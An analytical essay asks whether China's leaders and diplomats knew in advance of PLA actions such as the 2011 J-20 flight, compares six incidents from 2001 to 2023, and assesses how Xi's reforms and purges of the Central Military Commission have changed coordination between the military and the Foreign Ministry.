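All of this makes it plausible that Hu did not know the date, but it does not rule out that the timing was deliberate. A large crowd watched the first flight, so more than a few engineers knew of the plan to fly that day. Any senior officer who knew Gates's itinerary could have asked the engineers to wait until Gates had left, and Gates indicated that a delay would have been appropriate.

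### A message, but from whom?

Chinese censors usually deleted comments on sensitive military matters quickly but left the J-20 posts alone. The *Los Angeles Times* took this as a sign that the PLA wanted to show off its capabilities in front of Gates. Denmark also thought that China must have understood the political signal it was sending, even if Hu did not know the exact timing.

Photographs of a second Chinese stealth fighter similarly emerged in September 2012, just before talks in China with Gates's successor, Leon Panetta, according to Michigan Public (2012). The repeated timing makes chance a somewhat less convincing explanation for both episodes, though a leak is much easier to time than a first flight.

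Muscara also said that the anti-satellite test, a 2010 missile-defence test and the J-20's first flight all fell on 11 January. The dates match only if one uses Washington's date for the anti-satellite test and China's date for the flight, because it was already 12 January in China when the PLA destroyed the satellite.

The display may also have been meant for a Chinese audience. The analyst Andrew Erickson (2011) described a policy of "selective transparency", meant to win credit for new weapons at home as well as from potential rivals. People climbed trees near the airfield for a better view of the J-20, and a user of the Chinese news site 163.com wrote, "This moment made me cry." If the government wanted such enthusiasm, it had reason to leave the photographs up whether or not Gates was in Beijing.

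If the flight was a message to Washington, Hu may have approved it. Randy Schriver, a former senior State Department official, told Radio Free Asia that he was sceptical of the "rogue PLA narrative" and suspected that the civilian leaders had tacitly approved a more muscular military diplomacy. Stratfor's analysts thought Beijing was telling Washington that it would resume talks but expected to be treated as an equal.

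The flight would then be deliberate signalling, and Hu's surprise would have been either an act or a reaction to Gates's bluntness. But a week before his White House visit, Hu had little to gain from looking like a leader whose army ignored him. Baker suggested that Beijing might fake a split so that Washington would ease its economic pressure, but he had no direct evidence.

The PLA could also have sent the message without Hu. Some American officials speculated that the flight was partly an act of defiance against his order to improve relations with the Pentagon. Baker outlined one possible explanation, in which the flight was the military's reply to a shift in policy. China had answered American exercises in the region with its own for most of 2010, until the Foreign Ministry and other civilian officials supposedly won the argument for a friendlier line. Baker also said that China's political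 leaders might benefit from American criticism, because it stirred up nationalism and distracted people from economic troubles.

Defence Ministry officials told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the flight was "not targeted at any country". They would presumably have said this whether or not Hu knew about the flight, so their denial does little to settle the question.

### What one meeting can show

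A startled look is compatible with all of these explanations. Hu's confirmation later in the meeting doesn't settle the question either, because an aide could have told him in the meantime. The word "pre-planned" also proves little, since test flights of prototype fighters are planned in advance and Hu could have assumed that this one was. To settle the matter, outsiders would need something like his briefing papers, the order that authorised the flight, or evidence that he later demanded an explanation from the PLA.

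Hu most likely knew the J-20 was nearly ready but did not know it had flown that day. Someone in the PLA probably noticed that the flight would coincide with Gates's visit and either did not mind or welcomed the timing. This could all have happened without anyone disobeying an order to postpone the flight.

In *Stealth flight sparks China politics guessing game*, a Reuters analysis carried by International Business Times, the researcher Matt Durnin placed the real divide between the Foreign Ministry and the rest of the government, which did not regularly consult the ministry about how to explain such events abroad. This fits the 2007 anti-satellite test well, but in 2011 the person who seemed unaware was Hu, the chairman of the CMC. If he really did not know, a better link between the Foreign Ministry and the CMC might not have helped, because the information had not reached the top of the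 CMC either.

Drew Thompson of the Nixon Center, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that it would be "equally disturbing" if the PLA had snubbed Hu or if Hu had endorsed the flight. The difference matters to anyone negotiating with China, though. If Hu arranged the flight, he could also call off the next provocation. But if he had told the PLA to improve relations and nobody thought to apply that order to a test flight, even a sincere promise from China's top leader might fail because the people scheduling the next test did not connect it with their work.

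## Do other incidents show the same pattern?

Six incidents besides the 2007 anti-satellite test and the J-20 flight have also raised the suspicion that the PLA acts without telling China's diplomats, or even its leader. They took place between 2001 and 2023, under three party leaders. The useful questions about each are who ordered the act, who knew about it, how long the diplomats took to give an account, and what happened afterwards to the people responsible.

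### The EP-3 collision

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese naval fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 100 kilometres from Hainan, an island off southern China. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a PLA airfield on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for eleven days.

The PLA sent Wang to intercept the aircraft, but probably nobody ordered him to fly as close as he did. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told the US defence secretary at the time that Wang had no direct order and was reacting to Chinese propaganda about American spy flights, according to The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), a collection of participants' recollections. The CIA's China analysts also told the White House that Beijing had not planned the collision, as their former chief, Dennis Wilder, recalled in *Eleven Days Part II*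 (2026). Wang had a record of reckless flying, and had once come close enough to an American aircraft to show its crew his email address through the cockpit window.

A few weeks earlier, Blair had the US defence attaché in Beijing warn PLA officers that the interceptions were dangerous and that somebody would get hurt. He never found out whether those officers passed the warning on, so China's leaders may not have heard it.

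The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get the Foreign Ministry to talk to him until about nine that Sunday evening. US officials told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that the Chinese bureaucracy more or less shut down on Sundays. When the ministry summoned him, it was ready to accuse the EP-3 of entering Chinese airspace, ramming the fighter and landing without permission.

Half a day is quick compared with the twelve days of 2007, but the diplomats were repeating details that only the PLA could have supplied. Mulvenon's *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis* traces the information's likely route from the airfield up through the military hierarchy to the CMC and then to the Politburo's Standing Committee. No civilian would have seen it until it was nearly at the top. Chinese media never mentioned a civilian official going to the base to investigate. The PLA insisted that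 the EP-3's radio had still worked and that its crew had not asked to land. Mulvenon wondered how the PLA could know about the radio unless its own personnel had heard the crew's distress calls.

He thought the civilian leaders had no other information to go on. But Blair recalled later hearing at a seminar in Beijing that five different reports had come up from Hainan, including one from the governor and one from the senior party official there. Officials in Beijing needed time to work out which was right. Swaine writes in *China's Assertive Behavior Part Four* that the Foreign Ministry, the General Staff and the Ministry of State Security did not coordinate their intelligence. General Xiong Guangkai, the head of military intelligence, reportedly briefed Jiang Zemin, then the party leader, in person. The PLA's version may have prevailed because a trusted general delivered it and contradicting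 him would have been politically risky.

Jim Moriarty, the US embassy's political counsellor, remembered a meeting at which Prueher, a former naval pilot, used his hands to show why the Chinese version was physically impossible. The men Moriarty took for diplomats looked shocked, and he was convinced they had just realised that the PLA had deceived them. He was judging who they were by their clothes and what they thought by their faces, but his account fits Mulvenon's reconstruction.

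On 14 April China declared Wang a "revolutionary martyr". Yet when American flights resumed, Blair found the Chinese pilots much better disciplined, though the Americans had also made it known that their own fighters would be nearby. The leadership may have honoured the dead pilot while telling the others to keep their distance. If so, the lack of public punishment is weaker evidence of approval than it seems.

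Wang's manoeuvre is the closest thing to unauthorised action in these six cases, but it was one pilot's decision, not defiance by the PLA's command. The aftermath looks more like a cover-up. Larry Wortzel, a member of a US congressional commission on China, told Minnick he thought PLA leaders hid mistakes because the system punished people who admitted them. He did not think they exceeded their orders.

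### The submarine in the Ishigaki Strait

On 10 November 2004 a Chinese nuclear-powered submarine spent about two hours submerged in Japanese territorial waters while passing through the Ishigaki Strait, near Taiwan. Japan protested on 12 November. The Chinese envoy in Tokyo said the authorities were investigating, according to Fox News' *Japan Accuses China of Sub Incursion*. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said the ministry was holding an emergency meeting and conferring with other departments, according to a news report on Resilience. Four days later Vice Foreign Minister Wu Dawei expressed regret and blamed "technical errors" during normal training, according to The Japan Times' *China apologizes for sub intrusion* (2004).

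In *Scouting, Signaling, and Gatekeeping*, a study for the US Naval War College, Dutton (2009) found a navigation error implausible. The submarine would have had to be at least 75 nautical miles off course, and the seabed rises so steeply near the strait that its commander would have noticed. It also passed through without difficulty, which suggests that someone aboard knew the waters.

The passage put China's diplomats in a difficult position. They could not defend what the navy had done, because China's own reading of the law of the sea did not allow a submarine to travel submerged there. Hu Jintao was also due to meet Japan's prime minister at a summit in Chile within days.

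Dutton took the delay as a sign that the ministry really had not known, which agrees with the interviews that the Jamestown Foundation cited. He also thought naval commanders might have acted on their own to make a point to Japan, but there is much less evidence for this. He further suggested that the submarine was secretly mapping the seabed. The navy would then have had good reason not to tell the diplomats, who would need an explanation only if Japan detected the submarine. However, Han-class submarines like this one were noisy and fairly easy to track, which weakens this idea.

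Compartmentalisation is still the best explanation. It is unknown whether any leader approved the route. Hu had chaired the CMC for less than two months, so if a civilian approved the navy's patrol plans, it may have been Jiang.

### The carrier that China turned away

In November 2007 China refused to let the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk into Hong Kong for a long-planned Thanksgiving visit. More than 300 relatives of the crew had flown there to meet the ship, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A bid for better military relations with China*. Beijing reversed the decision after the US deputy secretary of state complained to the Chinese ambassador, according to The Financial Express' *China bars another US ship from HK*. By then the carrier was on its way back to Japan.

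About a week later, by the American account, Foreign Minister Yang Jiechi told President Bush that the refusal had been a misunderstanding. The next day Yang's spokesman, Liu Jianchao, said that reports of this remark did "not accord with the facts", according to the Taipei Times (2007). Fox News' *China* reports that Liu gave no reason for the refusal but complained that American arms sales to Taiwan and the honour Congress had given the Dalai Lama had harmed relations. Meanwhile, the White House was asking Beijing about press reports that someone in the Defence Ministry had given other reasons for the refusal.

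Liu also denied that China had received an American protest, according to Xinhua's *USS Kitty Hawk saga was no misunderstanding* (2007). But a Pentagon official, David Sedney, had delivered one, according to the Nautilus Institute's *The US-China Port Visit* (2007). It may have gone to a Chinese officer who did not tell the Foreign Ministry.

Swaine lists the refusal among possible examples of uncoordinated behaviour by the PLA. But that week China also turned away two American minesweepers seeking shelter from bad weather, and it refused a visit by the frigate USS Reuben James and a supply flight for the US consulate. So many refusals so soon after the Dalai Lama's award look more like deliberate signalling than one office's mistake. If they were, Chinese officials had evidently not agreed on how to explain them, and outsiders still do not know who made the decision. The Christian Science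 Monitor attributed both the refusal and the explanation that it was a "misunderstanding" to the PLA, whereas Bush had heard that explanation from the foreign minister.

### The Impeccable

On 8 March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS Impeccable, an unarmed American surveillance ship, about 120 kilometres south of Hainan. Gates later cited the confrontation as a sign of a disconnect between China's military and civilian authorities, but a 2012 report by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies cited it as a typical example of the two working together.

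According to the institute, the Chinese navy detected the ship on 5 March. Two days later a naval intelligence vessel ordered it to leave. The same day the State Oceanic Administration sent a patrol vessel, and the fisheries authority sent a patrol vessel and two trawlers. On 11 March the Foreign Ministry and the Defence Ministry both described the confrontation as normal law enforcement.

A captain's rash decision would not have brought together ships from three organisations. The evidence about the Foreign Ministry is weaker, because its diplomats had three days to learn the agreed line and may have played no part in the planning. It is also unclear whether Hu approved the operation. Still, the operation fits well with a deliberate signal to Washington that China objected to American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the band of sea in which a coastal state controls the resources.

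### Chumar and the balloon

Xi Jinping was in India in September 2014 when Chinese and Indian soldiers confronted each other at Chumar, on the disputed border in Ladakh. Prime Minister Narendra Modi raised the matter with him. Xi said publicly on 18 September that incidents could happen because the two countries had never marked the border, and that both governments could manage them. The standoff lasted until late September.

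The Chumar standoff continued while Xi was in Delhi, which could mean that his troops were slow to obey him or that he was using them to put pressure on Modi. Soon after he returned, he met senior PLA officers, and state media stressed loyalty and a smooth chain of command. Some observers connected this with Chumar, but Chinese leaders often demand loyalty from the army, and Xi was purging generals for corruption that year.

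A similar standoff had begun in April 2013, a month before Premier Li Keqiang visited India. The repetition makes the timing look deliberate, but patrols from the two armies often met along that border, and the press paid most attention to encounters near a summit. Local commanders could also have started the Chumar standoff over a road or a patrol route without asking Beijing. The public evidence does not clearly favour any of the three explanations.

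Even the PLA's involvement in the 2023 balloon incident is disputed. The Pentagon announced on 2 February that a Chinese surveillance balloon was over the United States, just before Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to leave for Beijing. By the next day the Foreign Ministry had said it was a civilian weather-research airship that the wind had blown off course. As in 2004, the diplomats expressed regret and blamed a mishap. Blinken postponed his trip, and an American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February.

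That June, President Joe Biden told political donors that Xi had not known the balloon was there. He may have been relying on intelligence, but he did not say so. Wilder told The Wire China that Xi never spoke to Biden during the crisis, although Biden asked many times. The PLA also refused a call from the US defence secretary. Wilder did not think this silence was unusual. Jiang and his ministers had also avoided phone calls in 2001, and Chinese contacts had told Wilder that their system did not let leaders improvise.

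If the balloon was for surveillance, as the Americans say, compartmentalisation is the most likely explanation. A leader who had approved a surveillance programme would not normally track each balloon, and this one disrupted a visit that Beijing wanted.

| Case | Who ordered it | Who knew beforehand | First explanation | What followed for those responsible | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
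| EP-3, 2001 | The PLA ordered the interception, probably not the manoeuvre | Nobody, though the PLA had an American warning | About half a day | Pilot honoured; discipline improved | Unauthorised action by one pilot |
| Submarine, 2004 | The navy; leader's role unknown | Probably not the Foreign Ministry | 6 days | Nothing public | Compartmentalisation |
| Kitty Hawk, 2007 | Unknown | Unknown | About a week, then contradicted | Nothing public | Deliberate signalling, poorly explained |
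| Impeccable, 2009 | The navy and two civilian agencies; leader's role unknown | The agencies at sea; Foreign Ministry uncertain | 3 days | Nothing public | Deliberate signalling |
| Chumar, 2014 | Unknown | Unknown | Days, from Xi himself | Nothing public | Undetermined |
| Balloon, 2023 | Unknown; China denies a military role | Unknown; Biden said Xi did not | 1 day | Nothing public | Compartmentalisation, tentatively |

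Again, little can be inferred from the delays about who knew. In 2001 the diplomats had the PLA's story within hours, probably because the PLA wanted it told. In 2004 the PLA had nothing to gain from an explanation, and Japan waited six days for one. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* lists misreading such delays among the mistakes American leaders are liable to make.

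### How Swaine and the Japanese institute sorted such cases

Swaine distinguished the fundamentals of foreign policy from lower-level military actions, which include incidents such as the submarine passage. He called coordination between military action and diplomacy at that lower level "virtually nonexistent", and he was fairly certain of this overall picture.

Swaine's study of crises is more cautious, and he called many of its findings tentative. It lists the submarine and Kitty Hawk incidents only as "possible" cases of unplanned or uncoordinated behaviour, alongside aggressive manoeuvres at sea and two clashes in the South China Sea. One of those clashes, with Vietnam in 1988, is a better candidate for unauthorised action than most of the incidents Americans usually cite. According to the writer Lu Ning, whom Swaine cites, China's leaders had told the naval force to stay on the defensive,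 and the commander on the scene gave the order that led to the fighting, apparently without approval from above.

Swaine also found that the PLA could shape a crisis without disobeying anyone. Early in a crisis, leaders sometimes relied heavily on PLA intelligence because nobody else could supply any in time. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, they reportedly accepted a plan for exercises and missile firings that the PLA had already drawn up, and never reconsidered it as the crisis developed.

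China could have set up a body like the US National Security Council to connect the two sides, but Swaine saw little support for one. The PLA did not want to give up its freedom of action, and the diplomats did not want officers involved in every major foreign policy decision.

The National Institute for Defense Studies found that coordination between the PLA and the Foreign Ministry was weak, but much better in maritime security, where the PLA often took the lead. The difference seemed to depend on whether the PLA regarded an activity as purely its own business. According to Sun Zhe, a Chinese professor who was advising a defence-industry association at the time, the PLA notified many military-related departments of the 2007 anti-satellite test, but not the Foreign Ministry, because it treated the launch as a "regular" test. It also described its drills in the summer of 2010 as regular exercises.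 The scholar Wang Yizhou complained that because the PLA believed it had the right to hold such events, the ministry had too little time to discuss them.

By Swaine's account, the General Staff's Operations Department was one of the departments that did not routinely consult the PLA's own foreign affairs staff. Yet it housed the office of the national committee on border and coastal defence, which coordinated the PLA with civilian agencies. Its officers evidently knew how to consult civilians when their job required it.

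### What the list leaves out

Incidents are on lists like this one because something went wrong. A patrol that the navy cleared with the Foreign Ministry, and that no foreign government noticed, gives analysts nothing to explain. These six cases therefore cannot show how often the PLA and the diplomats fail to coordinate, which would require comparing them with cases that went better.

China declared an air defence identification zone over the East China Sea on 23 November 2013. The Defence Ministry published the zone's coordinates and the rules for aircraft entering it, effective that morning, and its spokesman had answers ready. The Foreign Ministry defended the zone and rejected the American and Japanese protests. South Korea also objected, because the zone overlapped its own. Nobody had reason to think that the PLA had surprised China's diplomats, yet the foreign reaction was angrier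 than it had been to the submarine. An angry foreign reaction is therefore no sign that the PLA acted without the Foreign Ministry's knowledge.

The comparison is limited because a government has to announce an air defence zone publicly, and writing the announcement gave the ministries an occasion to talk. A submarine patrol or a weapons test does not require an announcement.

Dutton describes an incident that more closely resembles the submarine case. In November 2003, a Chinese diesel submarine went through Japan's Osumi Strait on the surface, flying its flag, and the Foreign Ministry called the voyage "normal training". All sides agreed that the passage was lawful, so the diplomats did not have to find out more. The ministry may have known about the voyage in advance, but it could also have given such a bland answer without knowing anything.

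The National Institute for Defense Studies also describes two operations far from China. Before the navy began escorting ships to protect them from pirates in the Gulf of Aden, the Foreign Ministry, the transport ministry and the PLA studied the shipping industry's request together, and the Foreign Ministry announced the deployment on 20 December 2008. In February 2011 China evacuated 35,980 of its citizens from Libya. The civilian headquarters that ran the evacuation had its office in the Foreign Ministry, and the foreign minister was one of its deputy commanders. But the civilians gave the PLA no orders, and the CMC decided separately to send a frigate and four transport aircraft.

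The institute drew partly on the PLA's newspaper and other Chinese media, which had strong reasons to describe the cooperation as smooth. But the Libyan operation began about six weeks after the J-20 flew during Gates's visit. The same leader and military hierarchy were in place for both, so a general inability to coordinate cannot explain the January incident.

In the successful cases, the PLA had a reason to involve civilians. It needed them to supply information, ships or diplomatic access in the Gulf of Aden and Libya, and its purpose over the East China Sea was to make an announcement. In 2004 and 2007, the navy and the weapons engineers could do everything themselves, and secrecy gave them a reason to. This supports compartmentalisation as an explanation for the submarine incident and the anti-satellite test, but the PLA excluded diplomats only from particular kinds of activity.

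Outsiders cannot tell how often this happened, because they do not know how many tests and patrols the PLA told the Foreign Ministry about, or how many it kept to itself without any foreign government complaining. If the anti-satellite missile had missed in January 2007, few people would have asked whether China's diplomats knew about the launch.

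## Has Xi Jinping brought the military and the diplomats closer together?

Six of the eight incidents between the EP-3 collision in 2001 and the balloon flight in 2023 took place before Xi Jinping became party leader in November 2012. He has since rebuilt the PLA's high command, set up a party commission on national security, and removed five of the six officers he put on the Central Military Commission (CMC) in 2022. His control over the PLA is much firmer than Hu Jintao's was. There is far less evidence that the PLA now tells the Foreign Ministry what it is about to do, and firmer control does not guarantee that it does.

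### The new high command

Until 2016, four general departments ran the PLA: the General Staff and the departments for political work, logistics and armaments. Wuthnow called them "semi-autonomous fiefdoms" in *Transforming China's National Security Architecture in the Xi Era* (2022), testimony to a US congressional commission. The armaments department had developed the anti-satellite weapon. In January 2016, Xi replaced the four departments with fifteen smaller departments, commissions and offices directly under the CMC.

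Under the old system, a chairman who wanted to know about a weapons programme depended heavily on the department that ran it. Xi took the discipline inspectors and legal authorities out of the political department, and the auditors out of the logistics department, and had them all report to the CMC. He can now check one group of officers' reports against another's. These channels are good for catching corruption and disobedience, but an auditor who might notice a missile programme's spending would have no reason to tell a diplomat when a test was due.

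In 2017 Xi cut the Central Military Commission from eleven members to seven. The heads of logistics and armaments lost their seats, as did the service chiefs, including the commander of the navy, whose ships and submarines had caused several of the earlier incidents. The secretary of the military's discipline commission gained a seat.

Xi also moved some civilian functions to the military. Since 2018 the CMC alone has controlled the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that it used to control jointly with the State Council. The coast guard, which had been under the State Oceanic Administration, now belongs to the armed police. When Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS Impeccable in 2009, the navy had to work with that administration and the fisheries authority. A similar operation would now need less consultation, because the navy and the coast guard both answer to the CMC. It would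 probably run more smoothly at sea, but the military would have to tell fewer civilians about it beforehand.

### What reaches the chairman

Under Hu Jintao, the uniformed vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission held a good deal of power. Xi revived the "chairman responsibility system", and a political campaign has since taught officers that the final decision is his. A commander considering an action that might upset a foreign government now has a strong reason to ask first, because deciding alone could look like taking over Xi's role. Unauthorised action has probably become less likely. But under this system officers must get approval from Xi, not the Foreign Ministry, and once they have it they may feel no need to consult anyone else.

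Xi's subordinates also have to decide which matters are important enough to send him. An officer who regards his test as "regular", as the PLA reportedly did in 2007, might not tell Xi the date. Wuthnow pointed out that Xi has so many responsibilities that he can spend little time checking on any one policy. Xi reportedly reviews the personnel files of candidates for posts as far down as corps commander, which must take some of his time.

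Xi has relied on aides to make up for this. He placed Zhong Shaojun, who had worked for him in Zhejiang province, in the CMC's General Office, where Zhong could act as gatekeeper and informant. Zhong's office was the obvious channel for warning Xi that a test would clash with a diplomatic event. Xi has not appointed a civilian vice-chairman, so no other civilian on the CMC could have passed on such a warning.

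In 2016 the reorganisation also moved the PLA's foreign affairs staff out of the General Staff and made them the Office for International Military Cooperation, one of the fifteen bodies under the CMC. This improved the office's formal position with the Joint Staff Department, which took over the General Staff's operational work, because the office is no longer a subordinate. But it ranks near the bottom of the fifteen. If the Foreign Ministry called after an unexplained launch, the office could pass on the question but had no power to make a commander answer it.

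### The party commissions

Xi created the National Security Commission in November 2013, partly because Chinese strategists thought agencies shared too little information. The group it replaced had met only as needed and had no permanent staff. The new commission, which Xi chairs, meets regularly and draws its staff from civilian and military agencies. This change could help the diplomats more than any of his others, since an officer and a diplomat in the same office could compare the military's test schedule with a list of foreign visits.

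Whether they do so is unknown. The party has not published the commission's full membership or explained how it makes decisions. Xi defines national security to include food supplies, epidemics and public finance, and the commission has counterparts down to the county level, so weapons tests may get little of its attention. *Xi Jinping and the National Security Commission*, a journal article from the commission's early days, found considerable confusion among subordinates and predicted that the commission would take a long time to mature. Wuthnow thought the commission's design made it better able to coordinate a crisis response, but he had no example of it doing so.

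The party's foreign affairs commission also brings the two sides together, because the defence minister has been a member. The minister in 2022 also sat on the CMC, but the present one, Admiral Dong Jun, does not. If Dong inherited the seat on the foreign affairs commission, he can tell its civilian members what the CMC has chosen to tell him, but he does not take part in the CMC's decisions.

### Control and information

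In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, set out to explain why leaders so often start international crises that they go on to lose. He studies how the rules for advising a leader affect the quality of the advice. He sorts governments by how easily diplomats, military officers and intelligence officials can get information to the leader, and by whether they can see and challenge one another's information.

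Jost calls institutions "integrated" when bureaucracies can easily report to the leader and check what the others are telling him. In a "siloed" system, each bureaucracy reports to the leader but cannot check what the others are telling him. A "fragmented" system keeps the bureaucracies out of the leader's decisions, so even information they already have may not reach him. Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, notes a fourth, "dictatorial" type, which is so rare that Jost spends little time on it.

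The classification depends on formal and informal rules, such as which officials sit on the bodies that advise the leader and whether lower-level committees share information. Jost's *Introduction* gives Pakistan in the 1990s as an example of silos. Diplomats, military officers and intelligence officials could brief the prime minister through a cabinet committee, but below that level they had few ways to share what they knew. India, by contrast, set up a National Security Council in the late 1990s with coordinators and committees for sharing such information.

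Jost classified the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and compared them with the results of the crises those countries started. Governments with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start a crisis and then fail to achieve their main aims. Nearly two in five leaders changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another, most of them after years in office. Leaders avoid integrated institutions when they fear their own officials, because well-informed officials are better able to embarrass or overthrow them.

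China has had all three types. In the spring of 1962 Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, was preparing to attack the mainland. Mao called a series of meetings where diplomats joined military officers and spoke fairly candidly. The Foreign Ministry suspected that Washington was not backing Chiang, and asked the Americans through the two countries' ambassadors in Warsaw. President Kennedy personally approved the reply. In *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, a ChinaTalk interview about the book, Jost said the Chinese cable reporting the reply went to Mao, the senior members of the Politburo, the Foreign Ministry, the CMC and the intelligence service. Mao moved troops into position but did not attack.

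By March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet force on the border, Mao had cut most of the foreign policy bureaucracy out of his decisions. He expected Moscow to back off. Some of his diplomats privately doubted that the Soviet threat was as serious as he thought, but this did not affect his decision. Moscow instead sent more forces, opened a second front in the west by August and was making veiled nuclear threats by autumn.

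Mao dominated the party and the army in both years, so his control cannot explain the difference. Jost argues that "mere dominance over a single bureaucracy" does not give a leader good information. A leader who controls the army still needs someone outside it who knows enough to question what the generals tell him.

The fragmented system continued after Mao's death until the 1980s, when China's leaders settled on silos. The chapter *China after Mao* in Jost (2024) uses the EP-3 collision to show how silos mislead a leader. Other evidence also indicates that Chinese agencies did not pool their intelligence about the collision.

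The silo describes well the arrangement that produces compartmentalisation, but Jost's evidence fits this subject imperfectly. He counts crises that a government started and lost, whereas the 2007 test was a weapons trial whose consequences China handled badly. Mastro also objects that Jost treats the information inside a bureaucracy as clearer and more complete than it usually is, and that leaders with good information still bend it to fit what they already believe. If the PLA had told diplomats about the 2007 test in advance, they might still have underestimated the foreign reaction, but they would have had time to write a statement.

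The data also stop in 2015, just before Xi broke up the general departments. For Xi's later years there is only Jost's judgement from the interview, and he warned that the evidence was poor. He was "reasonably convinced" that Xi had inherited a siloed system, with the main division between the CMC and the civilian bureaucracy. He thought Xi had tightened his own control of the PLA through the CMC instead of bringing officers and civilians together at lower levels, and that this lets the military send him information that no other part of the government has checked. Jost thought the National Security Commission was largely the old group under a new name, with much the same members and a mostly domestic agenda.

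### The case that Xi has solved the problem

Some people think that Xi's reforms have largely fixed the weakness that the 2007 test exposed, partly because he now has so much power. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping’s Centralization of Authority* (2022) found that he had centralised decisions in every area of policy. At the time of the 2007 test, Hu was the only civilian on the CMC, and Hu's predecessor had appointed two of its vice-chairmen, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, whom Xi later purged. On this view, the silence of 2007 resulted from a weak chairman and an army with other patrons, conditions that no longer exist.

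The record since the reorganisation gives some support to the idea that Xi has brought the two closer together. Only one of the well-known incidents, the balloon flight, came after it. The PLA also sometimes explains itself quickly. On 13 October 2026 Japan detected the aircraft carrier Liaoning and its escorts heading for the western Pacific. *PLA Watch #27*, an Asia Society newsletter (Morris, M’Ba and Ho 2026), reports that the Chinese navy announced the next day that the voyage was for "routine training" and was not aimed at any country. In 2004 Japan waited six days for an explanation of the submarine in the Ishigaki Strait.

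The comparison somewhat overstates what the reforms achieved. The navy could not have hidden an aircraft carrier, and the carrier's passage between two Japanese islands called for no apology, unlike the submerged submarine's presence in territorial waters. The navy also made the announcement itself, so the episode does not show whether the Foreign Ministry knew about the voyage in advance. The list of incidents may also be short only because foreign governments have not noticed, or have not complained about, the activities that the PLA kept to itself.

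The argument is strongest on unauthorised action. An officer who deliberately surprised Xi would take a far greater risk than one who surprised Hu. It is also reasonable to think that Xi hears about more of the PLA's plans than Hu did, though outsiders cannot tell how much more.

The case that Xi has brought the two closer is much weaker on compartmentalisation. Hu very probably knew about the anti-satellite programme, yet the Foreign Ministry had no statement ready. A stronger Hu would have made no difference unless he or someone working for him had thought to bring in the diplomats. Xi heads both the army and the party bodies that make foreign policy, so he can connect them whenever he wants to. But if he approves a secret test and sees no need to mention it, China's diplomats will know as little as they did in January 2007. Jost made a similar point about Xi's own mistakes in *The Bad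 Advice Plaguing Beijing's Foreign Policy* (2023), written less than three months after the balloon incident. Jost thought it likely that Xi would not have approved the operation had he known its consequences.

Better evidence of integration would be a case in which foreigners discovered a secret Chinese test and the Foreign Ministry had accurate facts and an agreed explanation from the first day. The ministry could do that only if someone had told it about the test beforehand.

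### Who has gone and who is left

The CMC that Xi appointed in October 2022 had seven members. He has since removed five of them.

| Member | Role | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | In office |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026; the party expelled him in September |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expelled in October 2025 |
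| Li Shangfu | Defence minister in 2023 | Dismissed in October 2023; in prison |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026; the party expelled him in September |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Lost his seat in June 2025; expelled in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice-chairman since October 2025; joined the Politburo in October 2026 |

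In May 2026 the courts sentenced Li for taking and offering bribes and his predecessor as defence minister, Wei Fenghe, for taking them, according to Confirmado's *La Justicia de China condena a muerte a dos exministros de Defensa* (2026). Dong, a former commander of the navy, has been minister since 2023, when Defense News' *China appoints new defense minister* (2023) reported his appointment.

The purge goes well below the CMC. Morris and colleagues report that in October 2026 the party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of sixteen senior officers, including several from the theatre commands and the services. The navy's commander, Hu Zhongming, missed that meeting and his career is probably over too, according to an article in The Diplomat summarised in Prokerala's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026). CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal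 about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) cites observers who said that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts in August.

Several of the men who fell had been important contacts for foreign governments. Representing the PLA abroad was a large part of Wei's and Li's job as ministers. Liu had spoken by video with the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in December 2023, and Zhang Youxia had received the US national security adviser in Beijing in August 2024. Liu and Zhang sat on the CMC, so they could tell Xi and his colleagues directly what the Americans had said. Zhang Shengmin, the only general now on the CMC, rose through discipline work. Dong still meets his foreign counterparts, but he has no seat on the commission he reports to.

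### What the purges show, and what they may cost

Xi has dismissed the most powerful officers in the country without any public sign of resistance, which is about as clear a demonstration of control as outsiders are likely to see. The purges do not prove that the generals had been running their own foreign policy. Zhang and Liu were officially charged with forming cliques, being disloyal and dishonest to the party, and selling their help with promotions, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). None of the charges involves an unauthorised operation or improper contact with foreigners.

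The charge of dishonesty casts doubt on the idea that the reforms gave Xi reliable information. Zhang had known Xi since childhood and served with him on the CMC for years. If Zhang was deceiving him, the separate inspectors and auditors took a long time to find out. If the charge was instead a pretext, as it may have been, other officers have learned that even a lifelong connection with Xi will not protect them. Neither possibility makes officers more likely to volunteer bad news.

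The sixteen included Zhong Shaojun, the aide from Zhejiang, and Fang Yongxiang, who had also directed the CMC's General Office. Two of the people best placed to tell Xi that a launch would coincide with a summit are therefore gone, and whoever does the job now knows what happened to them.

According to Jost, officials who are afraid of the leader tend to work out what he already thinks and look for evidence to support it, or to write reports too bland to be proved wrong. In 1979 Deng Xiaoping got much of his best information about the PLA's poor condition from informal conversations, because people would not be candid in formal settings. By then he had already committed himself to invading Vietnam. Jost thought Xi's dismissals had probably made officials less willing to speak frankly, but he stressed that most of the evidence comes from very junior officials. Outsiders do not know how freely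 senior officials speak to Xi.

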